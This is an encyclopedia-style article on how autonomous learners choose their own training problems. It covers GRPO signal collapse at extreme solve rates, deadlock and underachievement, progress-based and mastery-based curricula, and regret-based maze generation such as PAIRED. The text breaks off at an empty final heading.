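# Problem selection in autonomous learning: deadlocks and underachievement when a learner chooses its own tasks

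## How a learner picks its own problems, and why it can stall

Problem selection in autonomous learning is the part of a machine-learning system that chooses what the system practises next. In most machine learning, people collect examples or exercises in advance, and a training program works through them. An autonomous learner repeatedly chooses its own problems, based on the results of its earlier attempts. It may pick from a stock of existing problems, adjust the settings of a program that generates mazes, or, if it is a language model (a program that produces text), write new problems. The order and mix of problems it trains on is its curriculum. A method counts as teacher-free when neither a person nor a stronger model picks the problems, even if a separate algorithm or a second copy of the learner picks them.

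Some algorithms choose tasks by learning progress, the recent change in performance on a task, and others by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score. Much recent work with language models uses the solve rate, p, the share of a learner's attempts at a problem that succeed. The literature is young. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take part in their own improvement. About 74% of them dated from 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

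### The loop

Most of these systems run a version of the same loop. The learner chooses or writes a problem and attempts it several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A checker marks each attempt, for instance by running a program or comparing a final answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the learner to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, and the adjusted learner chooses again.

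When a language model writes its own problems, designers usually split the work between a proposer, which writes the problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Both can start as copies of one model, and this kind of training is called self-play. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide each round into question generation, question selection, answer generation and answer evaluation, followed by updates to both the proposer and the solver.

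In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), for example, the solver attempts each proposed task eight times. These attempts serve only to estimate the solve rate, which feeds into the proposer's reward. A validity gate rejects problems that are not well-formed and checkable, and the proposer gets no reward for them. The solver then trains. As it improves, old tasks become easy, so the proposer has to explore further and compose longer tasks to keep getting rewards. The solve rate therefore affects both which tasks the proposer is rewarded for and whether the solver can learn anything from them.

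### When every attempt gets the same mark

That second point depends on the update step. A widely used algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on the DeepSeekMath model. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own behaviour. A common older design trains a second network to estimate how well the learner ought to do, and scores each attempt against the estimate. GRPO does without that network and uses the average of a group of attempts at the same problem as the yardstick. An attempt with reward r receives the advantage

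A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

and the update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two out of eight attempts succeed. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that the checker grades correctly in both cases, and that the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable while this happens. Such problems also reduce how much the learner gains from the others in the batch. *Selective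 Rollout* (2026) explains that the update averages over every attempt, including those with zero advantage, so when half the attempts have zero advantage, the update is half as large.

How often this happens follows from the solve rate. Let r be the mark for a single attempt, 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average of r is p, and so is the average of r², because 0 and 1 equal their own squares. The variance of r is the average of r² minus the square of the average of r, which gives p − p², or p(1 − p). This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = ½. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls this variance "learnability" and uses it to assess questions. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) proves that the expected variance within a group of g attempts is slightly smaller, p(1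 − p)(g − 1)/g.

If the attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸ and all eight succeed with probability p⁸, so the probability of a mixed group is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Solve rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts give a mixed result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 7.7% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 33.7% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.090 | 57.0% |
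| 20% or 80% | 0.160 | 83.2% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99.2% |

Which column matters depends on the version of the algorithm. Some versions only subtract the group mean, so the variance determines the size of the update. The formula above also divides by the standard deviation, which gives every mixed group about the same total strength, whether it has one success in eight or four. The learning signal is then weak at very low and very high solve rates because mixed groups are rare. Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups of eight are uniform once the solve rate drops below 8.3%. Sixteen attempts lower that threshold only to 4.2%, so avoiding uniform groups by adding attempts takes a lot of compute.

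Uniform groups are common. He and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, with eight attempts per problem, and found that 28% to 45% of groups were uniform and so carried no signal. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% all correct. Across 245 training set-ups, the share of uniform groups in the first hundred steps correlated with final accuracy at −0.785. The set-ups also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which themselves affect accuracy, so the correlation works better as a warning sign than as a measure of how much uniform groups reduce accuracy.

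The arithmetic proves that problems with solve rates of 0 or 1 are useless to this algorithm, but the evidence that ½ is the best target is weaker. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) compared targets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and got the best results at 0.5. The comparison covered only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model. A high variance also shows only that attempts differ in outcome, and the difference may not be worth learning.

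The signal vanishes because the method combines pass/fail marks with a comparison inside the group, not because of how learning works in general. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement-learning failures, recommends graded rewards wherever the task allows them, because partial credit separates one failed attempt from another. *RLVP* (2026) scores the steps as well as the outcome, so four failed attempts at fixing a bug can still earn different marks if one ran the tests and another issued a destructive command. Other methods discard groups in which every attempt gets the same mark and draw new ones. In He and colleagues' comparison, one such resampling method raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 65.0% to 68.3% but used 1.8 times as many attempts. Resampling helps only if the pool contains problems of the right difficulty, so the choice of problems still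 matters.

### Deadlock and underachievement

A learner is in deadlock when no problem it would choose produces any further learning. It underachieves when it keeps learning, or plateaus, below the level it could reach with better-chosen problems and the same compute. Neither word has a settled technical meaning. In computing, "deadlock" usually means that processes are each waiting for another to release something, and "underachievement" comes from education. Writers on self-improving models describe overlapping failures as "advantage collapse" (He and colleagues), "self-evolution degeneration" (Wang and colleagues) and "curriculum collapse" (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*).

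The definition of deadlock includes the words "would choose" because a useful problem may be within reach even though the selection rule never picks it. No number of attempts helps when the solve rate is exactly 0, but at a solve rate of one in a thousand, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts is mixed, with both successes and failures. With a finite budget, the two rates can look identical.

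One of Aphale and Liu's runs came close to deadlock. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on worked solutions, making 5.8 passes through the data, and then switched to GRPO. The model's solve rate started at 18.7%, the highest of the five versions they compared, but fell to 2.0% after 200 steps of GRPO. At that solve rate, the formula predicts that 85% of groups are dead. (This is an estimate, because the solve rate comes from a 40-problem test set and not from the training problems.) The chance of at least one success in ten attempts fell from 52.7% at step 50 to 17.6% at step 200, then recovered only to 33.1% by step 400, so the run never locked completely. The training problems were suitable at the outset, since the researchers had kept only those that a middling version of the same model could sometimes solve, but the model later became too weak for them.

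Underachievement is harder to detect. Uniform groups and tiny updates are visible in a training log, but detecting a shortfall requires a comparison, usually with a second run that uses different problems and the same compute. Occasionally one run is enough, because its earlier and later rounds can be compared. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero, a proposer–solver system for mathematics, for fifteen rounds. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. They also fitted a small separate model to each round's questions and answers and measured how poorly it predicted the next round's text. By that measure, the amount of new material had dropped to zero at round 3, one round before the peak. Reward variance, which p(1 − p) describes, showed no such early sign.

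### Routes to a stall

Problems that are too hard stall a learner by producing the all-fail groups described above. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance across training checkpoints. Some of that correlation must come from weaker models failing more problems.

Problems that are too easy are more misleading, because the learner's score on them keeps rising. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) describes a system in which a proposer writes questions about a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and a solver answers them. It reports that when the proposer was frozen, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on an outside set of multi-step questions fell after training step 80. The solver ended 14.36 points behind the full system.

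A malformed problem has a missing condition, a contradiction or a wrong answer key. A validity gate removes many of these, but if most of the proposer's output is invalid, the solver is left with few problems to work on. The malformed problems that the gate misses do more harm as the learner improves. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, small checker errors can dominate the remaining signal once most problems are nearly solved, and learning often levels off at that point.

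A proposer's questions can become repetitive even when their wording varies. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that nearly all of a proposer's loss of variety happened between its first and second rounds, while standard measures of textual overlap stayed flat throughout. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), questions that look different may require the same reasoning, and a proposer that avoids repeats within one batch may return to old questions in the next.

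The last route is choosing problems that are irrelevant to the goal. A learner that solves exactly half of some family of problems gets the strongest possible signal, and it can improve steadily at them without getting closer to what its designers wanted. The signal, p(1 − p), depends only on the solve rate, so a filter based on it removes problems that are too hard or too easy but keeps irrelevant ones and many repetitive ones. Good scores are weak evidence that training is going well. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Wu and colleagues that repeated rounds of self-training raised a model's success rate while its answers grew less varied, its performance on unfamiliar material fell, and it came to favour easier problems.

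### Why let the learner choose

Despite these many ways to fail, there is a practical reason to let the learner choose its own problems, which is that people cannot keep up. Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation becomes more expensive as a model's reasoning grows longer, and that experts need help once tasks reach the limit of their ability. A fixed set of exercises also provides less signal as the learner improves and solve rates drift towards 1. A curriculum that adapts to the learner can expose weaknesses the fixed set no longer reveals.

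There is some direct evidence that a learner benefits from choosing its own problems. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trained a model on optimisation problems that the model wrote itself, discarding any that the model solved in none or all of eight attempts. When the proposer was not trained, average accuracy on outside tests dropped from 81.6% to 75.1%. However, Yang and colleagues report that existing closed loops improve on the initial model and then level off below what training with correct answers achieves.

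*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest formal argument for autocurriculum, in which a model uses its own performance to decide which problems to focus training on. Its first result concerns supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating an expert's worked solutions. To reach an error rate of ε without a curriculum, the learner needs about d/ε problems, each with a full worked solution, where d measures the complexity of its class of possible models. With autocurriculum it still needs about d/ε problems, but the number of worked solutions falls to about d multiplied by powers of log(1/ε). The reduction is exponential because the number of worked solutions now depends on the logarithm of 1/ε instead of 1/ε itself. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% multiplies d/ε by 100 but only doubles the logarithm.

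The method adapts boosting, a classical technique that combines weak predictors into a strong one. In each round, a checker marks the current models' answers, and the learner requests worked solutions mainly for problems those models tend to get wrong. The learner then trains a new model to 75% accuracy on those problems. The final answer is the most common one among all the models. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

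The assumptions are strong: some model in the class must be perfect, each problem must have a single correct answer, the checker must never err, and an expert must be available to provide flawless solutions, so this part still needs a teacher. The basic theorem also covers only models that always give the same output for the same input. For models with randomness, the guarantee is only that the model is right at least three times in five on nearly all problems. The saving also depends on judging only the final answer, and would disappear if every step of the reasoning had to be correct.

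A separate theorem covers reinforcement learning without an expert. The learner starts from a reference model that produces the correct reasoning with probability at least 1/C on every problem. The number of attempts grows as dC/ε without a curriculum and as dC + d/ε with one. For C = 1,000 and a target error ε of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, a curriculum reduces the number of attempts from 100,000d to 1,100d, which is a large but not exponential gain.

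In both theorems the learner concentrates on problems it gets wrong, rather than aiming for a solve rate of ½ as advised. The difference comes from how the learner gets a correct solution. In the first theorem, the expert supplies it. In the second, the learner samples from the reference model until it finds one, which takes on the order of C attempts. GRPO with eight attempts has no expert and far too few samples, so it learns nothing from the problems it fails. The theorems also cover selection from a given set of problems with a fixed reference model, and the method drops problems the reference model cannot solve, which are the ones on which a real learner deadlocks.

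A sequel by the same group, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), addresses that gap by letting the learner cut long problems into shorter ones. If a learner gets one block of a computation right half the time, it gets twenty blocks in a row right about once in a million tries, so practice on the full problem is hopeless. The sequel proves that competence on single blocks is enough to learn the full problem, provided the learner trains on blocks first and then joins them. The proof applies to a stylised class of step-by-step computations, in which the current state contains everything required for the next step and a checker can test the state at any point.

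## Teacher–Student Curriculum Learning: choosing the task with the fastest progress

Researchers were trying to let programs choose their own problems decades before language models wrote exercises. One of the most influential rules is to favour the task on which the learner is improving fastest. Its 2017 version for neural networks followed earlier work on what a learner should find out next and when it should give up.

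### Two forerunners

Scott and Markovitch (1989), in *Learning Novel Domains Through Curiosity and Conjecture*, described DIDO, a program that explored unfamiliar domains without an external teacher. DIDO looked for informative examples with a heuristic based on Shannon's uncertainty function, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes/no question, the function equals 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and falls to 0 as one answer becomes certain. In a companion paper, *Uncertainty Based Selection of Learning Experiences*, they argued that a learner has an advantage over an outside agent in choosing its experiences, because which examples are informative depends on the learner's current knowledge, which the outside agent cannot see. In *Experience Selection and Problem Choice in an Exploratory Learning System* (1993), they treated problem choice as a separate task in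 which the learner decides which defect in its knowledge to repair next.

Choosing tasks by uncertainty alone is risky, because some things stay uncertain however long a learner studies them. The outcome of a fair coin toss still has 1 bit of uncertainty after a learner has seen a million tosses. A learner can only notice that it is wasting its time on such a task by tracking whether its errors are shrinking.

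Shultz, Doty and Dandurand (2012), in *Knowing When to Abandon Unproductive Learning*, built that check into a neural network that grows as it learns. In each cycle the network recruits a new unit and then adjusts its output connections to reduce its error. At the end of the cycle, a stopping rule compares the error with that of the previous cycle:

1. If the error has changed by more than a threshold times the previous error, set a counter to 0 and continue.
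2. If it has not, and the counter already equals a number called the patience, abandon the problem.
3. Otherwise add 1 to the counter and continue.

With a threshold of 0.15 and a previous error of 40, the error has to change by more than 6 to count as progress. The patience was 2, so the network quit after three stagnant cycles in a row.

They tested the rule on a problem with two input numbers, where the correct output is positive if exactly one of them is above 0.5. To make the problem partly unlearnable, they replaced some of the correct outputs with random ones. In a typical pair of runs at a threshold of 0.15, the network abandoned a half-random problem after 99 passes through the data and stopped training on the fully learnable one after 420.

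The average results over 20 networks were worse. The networks worked longest on problems that were 90% learnable and spent much of the extra effort memorising the random answers, so their error on new examples rose. A threshold of 0.3 prevented nearly all of that rise. It also removed the networks' preference for moderately difficult problems, which other researchers had observed in infants. Shultz and colleagues also found that a network's initial error on a problem did not predict whether the problem was learnable, so the network had to try each problem before ruling it out. Their rule determines when the network leaves a problem but doesn't select the next one.

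### The 2017 algorithm

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, TSCL, that uses progress to choose among tasks without a human teacher. The student is the model in training. The teacher is a short algorithm that tracks the student's scores and picks the next task from a list that people have drawn up.

After each practice session, the teacher receives a reward r, the change in the student's score since it last practised the same task. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the student's total improvement across all tasks. "Teacher–Student Curriculum Learning" uses this reward because a beginner may never succeed at the final task, so rewarding only success on that task, though preferable, could leave the teacher with no feedback. The paper assumes that the final task contains the elements of the earlier ones, so that good scores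 on those would carry over.

Single scores are noisy, so the teacher keeps a running estimate of progress, Q, for each task:

Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

The researchers set α to 0.1, so each update keeps nine-tenths of the old estimate. If Q is 0.02 and the score rises from 40% to 50%, the new Q is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.028. They compared four versions of the teacher, with K set to 10 in their experiments:

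| Version | How the teacher measures progress on a task |
|---|---|
| Online | The difference between the two most recent scores |
| Naive | The slope of a straight line fitted to K scores from K consecutive sessions |
| Window | The slope of a line fitted to the last K scores, whenever they occurred |
| Sampling | One of the last K score changes, drawn at random, with no running estimate |

The Naive and Window versions compute the slope by ordinary linear regression. If x is the score at time t, and t̄ and x̄ are the averages over the K scores, the slope is Σ(t − t̄)(x − x̄) / Σ(t − t̄)². The Naive version has to finish all K sessions before switching tasks, even when the student is clearly not improving, while the Window version can switch after every session.

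The teacher then ranks tasks by the absolute value of Q. Suppose a student has reached 95% on two-digit sums and slips to 85% while it practises three-digit ones. Its progress on two-digit sums is now negative, so a rule that rewarded only improvement would avoid the task the student is forgetting. With the absolute value, the teacher assigns as much practice to a task whose score fell ten points as to one whose score rose ten points.

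There are two ways to turn these estimates into a choice. The ε-greedy method picks a random task with probability ε, which the researchers set to 0.1, and otherwise picks the task with the largest |Q|. The Boltzmann method picks each task with a probability proportional to e^(|Q|/τ), so a smaller τ gives differences in |Q| more effect. At the researchers' setting of τ = 0.0004, a task whose |Q| is larger by 0.001 is about twelve times as likely to be picked. The basic Sampling version instead draws one past change for each task and picks the task with the largest change. It assigns untried tasks a change of 1 so that every task gets a turn.

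### Addition and the Minecraft maze

The first test was to teach an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time, to add nine-digit numbers. Such networks need a curriculum to learn addition in reasonable time. *Learning to Execute* (2014) had already reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit sums with a hand-made curriculum called "combined". The TSCL experiments used sums of different lengths as tasks and counted the training steps needed to reach 99% accuracy. After each step, the teacher received a validation score for every task, so it could detect forgetting even on tasks it had not just chosen.

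When a single number set the maximum length of both inputs, the versions that used the absolute value needed fewer steps than the hand-made curriculum and than uniform sampling, which gives every task an equal share. When the two lengths could vary separately, the advantage mostly disappeared, and Matiisen and colleagues found a hand-made curriculum hard to beat and uniform sampling competitive. The Window version did best in the first case and the Naive version in the second. These rankings are tentative because there were only three runs per setting, but using the absolute value helped almost every version.

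The second test took place in the video game Minecraft, where an agent had to find a target in a maze. The five tasks progressed from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the four-room maze made no progress because it almost never reached the target by chance. Uniform practice on all five tasks worked, but TSCL was about ten times as fast. It matched a manual schedule of 200,000 steps on the first task, 400,000 on each of the next three and 600,000 on the last.

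These results also rest on three runs and leave out some failures. The single room was so easy that the agent could collect almost the full reward by driving backwards in circles. A penalty for moving backwards usually fixed this, but the researchers still had to discard some unsuccessful runs. The published curves therefore show how well TSCL works once the agent starts learning, but not how often it fails to start.

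### When both curves are flat

Suppose a learner's last ten scores are all 95% on task A and all 0% on task B. Both slopes are zero, so the teacher treats a task the learner has nearly mastered the same as one it has never managed. The Boltzmann method gives each task half the practice. The ε-greedy method depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. If that rule selects A, then B gets 5% of the practice, which is half of the 10% of choices made at random.

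Whether this is a deadlock depends on B. If B needs a skill that neither task can build, no choice of task helps. If one attempt at B in a thousand succeeds, the learner is only underachieving. It can expect its first success after about 2,000 attempts in total if it splits its practice evenly, and after about 20,000 if B gets 5% of the practice. Matiisen and colleagues expected the teacher to return to uniform sampling once all the learning curves were flat, but in their idealised picture the curves flatten because the student has mastered every task.

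Noise shifts practice towards the wrong task. If each score is a single pass or fail, about 40% of ten-attempt windows for A contain at least one failure, and nearly all of those have a non-zero slope. Every window for B is ten zeros, so its slope is zero. Because the rule ignores the sign of the slope, random variation on A counts as progress or forgetting, and A gets more practice.

In *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*, Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020) recorded both kinds of waste in one training run. The agent had three tasks in a simple grid world: unlock a door, unlock a door and pick up a box behind it, and do the same with a ball blocking the door. Before it could unlock the door, it spent 66% of its time on the two harder tasks, about the share an even split would give them. Around step 500,000, it had learned the first two tasks but still spent 90% of its time on them.

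Their alternative measures how well the learner has mastered each task, on a scale from its lowest to its highest average score on that task so far. A person supplies a diagram showing which tasks should come before others. The learner then mainly practices tasks that it has not mastered but whose prerequisites it has. In the example, with A marked as the prerequisite of B, the learner would move on to B.

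Ten agents trained with each rule on six maze tasks. Even the better agents under the progress rule still scored close to zero on every task after 10 million steps, whereas at least a quarter of those under the mastery rule scored above 0.7 on five of the six tasks within 5 million. But if the diagram omits a prerequisite, the mastery rule will keep choosing a task the learner cannot yet learn.

### When one task is a precondition of another

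In these mazes, A is a prerequisite of B because practising A builds ability that B requires. In other settings, the learner has to carry out A each time before it can attempt B. This creates a new weakness in the progress rule, because once the learner has mastered A, it stops making progress on A and the rule no longer selects it, so the learner rarely gets the chance to practise B.

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks*, Santucci, Baldassarre and Cartoni (2019) studied this with a simulated humanoid robot that learned to light up six floating spheres by touching them. Their original system, GRAIL, rewarded itself for improvement in its predicted success at each sphere. It treated task choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner finds out which of several options gives the most reward. When the six spheres were independent, GRAIL learned to light them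 in about 1,700 trials.

The researchers then made three spheres work only when a switch was on and the other three only when it was off, and set the switch at random before each trial. After 4,000 trials, GRAIL was above 80% on just two spheres. A second system, C-GRAIL, kept separate estimates for each state of the switch and learned all six in about 2,000 trials.

In the hardest version, the spheres formed two chains of three, and the robot had to light each chain in order. Lighting the first sphere of one chain also blocked the other chain until the next reset. C-GRAIL now had the state of every sphere as input, but it still failed to master the last sphere in either chain. It assigned a value to the last sphere once the first two were lit, but it had already mastered those two and was making no further progress on them, so it had no incentive to light them.

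The third system, M-GRAIL, treated task choice as a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. It learned the value of each goal g in each state s with a standard method, Q-learning:

Q(s, g) ← Q(s, g) + 0.1 [r + 0.3 max Q(s′, g′) − Q(s, g)]

Here r is the robot's improvement on the goal it has just practised, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is the value of the best goal available there. If practice on the third sphere is worth 1 and the first two offer no improvement, the second sphere gets a value of 0.3 and the first 0.09. Both values are above zero, so the robot keeps lighting the spheres it has mastered so that it can practise the one it has not yet learned. M-GRAIL fully learned five spheres in 6,000 trials and came close to 90% on the sixth.

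The factor of 0.3 suits short chains. Over eight steps it would shrink a reward of 1 to less than 0.0001, so longer chains would need a larger factor. Value also passes back only from a task that has already shown some improvement, so if the robot never lights the third sphere by chance, no value passes back from that task.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) applies the same framework to learning itself. The state is the current learner, and each choice of task changes the learner slightly. The full value of practising a task has three parts: the progress on that task, the immediate effect on every other task, and the progress that later practice can make as a result. Picking the task with the fastest progress is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practising one task has no immediate effect on the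 others, and practising it does not change what the learner can gain from later practice. A curriculum is useful largely because the last two conditions fail.

Their method asks a language model, once before training, which tasks are likely to help with which others. It then multiplies measured progress on a task by a factor that grows with the number and importance of the unsolved tasks it should help. If measured progress is zero, the product is also zero, so the method adds a separate estimate of whether direct practice is likely to produce progress yet, based on the learner's performance on tasks it would normally master earlier. That estimate could break the tie between A and B in favour of B.

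The researchers tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival and crafting game for reinforcement-learning research. When the aim was to learn a single difficult goal, the method made substantial progress on goals where the ordinary progress rule made little or none. When the aim was to learn all 256, the method sped up learning only slightly for a learner limited to basic actions, and more for one that could reuse learned behaviours as building blocks. The method is not strictly teacher-free, because the language model supplies outside knowledge about the order of tasks.

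### Thousands of goals

TSCL keeps a record for every task, which works for five mazes but not for a large set of goals. Filling a ten-score window for each of 25,000 goals takes 250,000 attempts, and the early scores are out of date by the time the last window is full. Grouping similar goals reduces the number of attempts, but someone has to define the groups.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates progress with a language model trained to predict, from the text of a goal, the probability that the learner will succeed. The system keeps older versions of this model and measures progress as the absolute difference between the current and older predictions. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, an attempt at one goal also updates the estimates for similar goals the learner has not tried.

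The test environment was a text game in which the learner picks up objects, grows plants from water and seeds, and feeds animals. In this game, 80% of the goals were impossible, for example because the scene contained no water. Another 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% raising a herbivore, and 0.1% raising a carnivore, or about 25 goals in a set of 25,000.

Across 500,000 attempts and eight repetitions, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach 90% success in every category. On goals absent from training, its predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average. A method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53 because it predicted zero success for any new goal. Using expert-defined groups reduced the error slightly, to 0.09, and produced faster learning.

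MAGELLAN does not remove the problem of flat curves. In one experiment, the learner had mastered picking up objects and growing plants, and its estimated progress was zero on every goal, so all the methods had to explore at random. A learner that picks uniformly among goals tries a herbivore goal 0.7% of the time. If it instead picks uniformly among five groups, four for the families of possible goals and one for the impossible goals, it tries a herbivore goal 20% of the time. The method with expert-defined groups did find new sources of progress faster. Gaven and colleagues used a language model with only 248 million parameters and caution against extending their results to real-world settings.

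Language-model training uses similarly large collections of problems. *Actor-Curator* (2026) chooses problems to improve average performance across the whole collection, not just the current batch. According to *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a sampler that follows only the learning signal can keep returning to a narrow set of productive problems and neglect others that would also be useful.

### A simulation of students

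People who choose their own exercises can waste practice in the same way. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of human learners built from records of 261 school students who used tutoring software. The records covered equation solving (58 problems, 10 skills) and graph interpretation (31 problems, 13 skills). In each run, 1,000 simulated students repeatedly chose a skill, worked through a problem that used it and received a new estimate of their mastery. A skill counted as mastered when the estimated probability that the student knew it passed 95%.

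The researchers compared eight rules for choosing which skill to practise and counted over-practice, meaning practice on skills the student had already mastered. A risk-averse rule picked the skill whose estimated mastery would fall least if the practice went badly. It produced an average of 30.28 unnecessary practice opportunities in equation solving and 28.93 in graph interpretation. The other seven rules averaged 1.73 and 3.22. Weakness targeting, which picks the skill with the lowest estimated mastery, produced the least over-practice in equation solving, with an average of 1.26. Noh and colleagues suggest that the risk-averse rule favours strong skills because their estimated mastery would fall little if practice went badly.

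Weakness targeting has an advantage in this simulation that it would not have with tasks A and B. In the knowledge model behind the mastery estimates, a student has some chance of learning a skill at every opportunity, so practicing the weakest skill can usually help. For a learner stuck at 0% on B, the same rule would choose B every time, even if practice could never help. The simulated students also kept one strategy throughout, while real students can change theirs.

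Limiting the choice of skill removed most of the over-practice under the risk-averse rule. When the software offered only skills just below the mastery threshold, over-practice fell to 1.83 in equation solving and 3.22 in graph interpretation. Offering only the weaker skills reduced it less, to 12.88 and 14.46. In equation solving, leaving the choice of skill free but favouring harder problems reduced over-practice to 1.98. Limiting skill choice made little difference to most of the other strategies.

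## Generated mazes: choosing levels by regret

Most of the teachers described so far pick from tasks that people designed in advance. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm also generates the tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its name. A developer supplies a simulator with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the algorithm fills them in to suit the agent's current ability. Each complete set of settings is a level. The aim is to train an agent that can also solve levels it has never seen.

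The simplest generator, domain randomisation, chooses the settings at random. It ignores what the agent can do, and randomly placed walls rarely form anything like a maze.

### Replacing failure with regret

One way to adapt the levels is to reward the generator whenever the agent does badly, to expose the agent's weak spots. A generator trained this way learns to wall off the goal, because the agent does worst on levels that nobody could solve. Dennis and colleagues saw the same effect with a simulated hopping robot, where the generator applied forces to the robot's joints. They limited the forces at first and relaxed the limit over 300 rounds of training. Once the generator could apply full force, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

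Their method, PAIRED, rewards the generator for regret instead. On an impossible level even a perfect agent fails, so the regret is zero. The best achievable score is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its score as a stand-in. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles one at a time.
2. The learner and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
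3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the learner's average score.
4. Training rewards the generator and the antagonist for high regret, and the learner for low regret.

Suppose an agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, minus a little for each step it takes, and 0 if it never gets there. Three mazes might then produce these scores:

| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Learner's average score | Generator's reward for failure (1 − learner's score) | Generator's reward for regret |
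|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: the goal is walled off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trivial: the goal is straight ahead | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Learnable: the goal is behind two corners | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Rewarding the generator for regret instead of failure leads it to build the learnable maze rather than the impossible one. Each step lowers an agent's score, so among mazes that only the antagonist can solve, it scores higher on the shorter ones, and the generator earns most from the easiest maze the learner still fails. Once the learner also scores 0.80 behind two corners, that maze earns the generator nothing, and the generator has to find a harder one. However, if a maze is solvable but neither agent ever solves it, its estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible maze.

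Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run. On a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, agents whose generator was rewarded when they failed succeeded in 10%, and agents trained on random levels succeeded in none. On another, called Maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%, respectively.

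### What the guarantee covers

In PAIRED, the learner plays against the generator and antagonist. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, and the generator and antagonist are jointly playing their best response to the learner, then the learner has a minimax-regret policy, meaning that its largest regret on any level is as small as possible.

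A second theorem shows why that is useful. Suppose successes score between 0.7 and 1, failures score between 0 and 0.1, and a single policy solves every solvable level. That policy's regret is at most 0.3. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.6 there, so a minimax-regret learner must solve every solvable level. The theorem requires the gap between the worst success and the best failure to be wider than the spread within either group.

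Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that convergence is unlikely when both the generator and the learner are neural networks. They proved convergence for a simpler design, which replaces the generator with a list of probabilities over a fixed set of levels and adds a bonus for spreading probability across the levels. The guarantee is only local, meaning that training reaches a point where small changes bring almost no improvement to either side. They also relaxed some of the proof's assumptions in the version they tested, because it performed better that way.

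### Regret that training cannot remove

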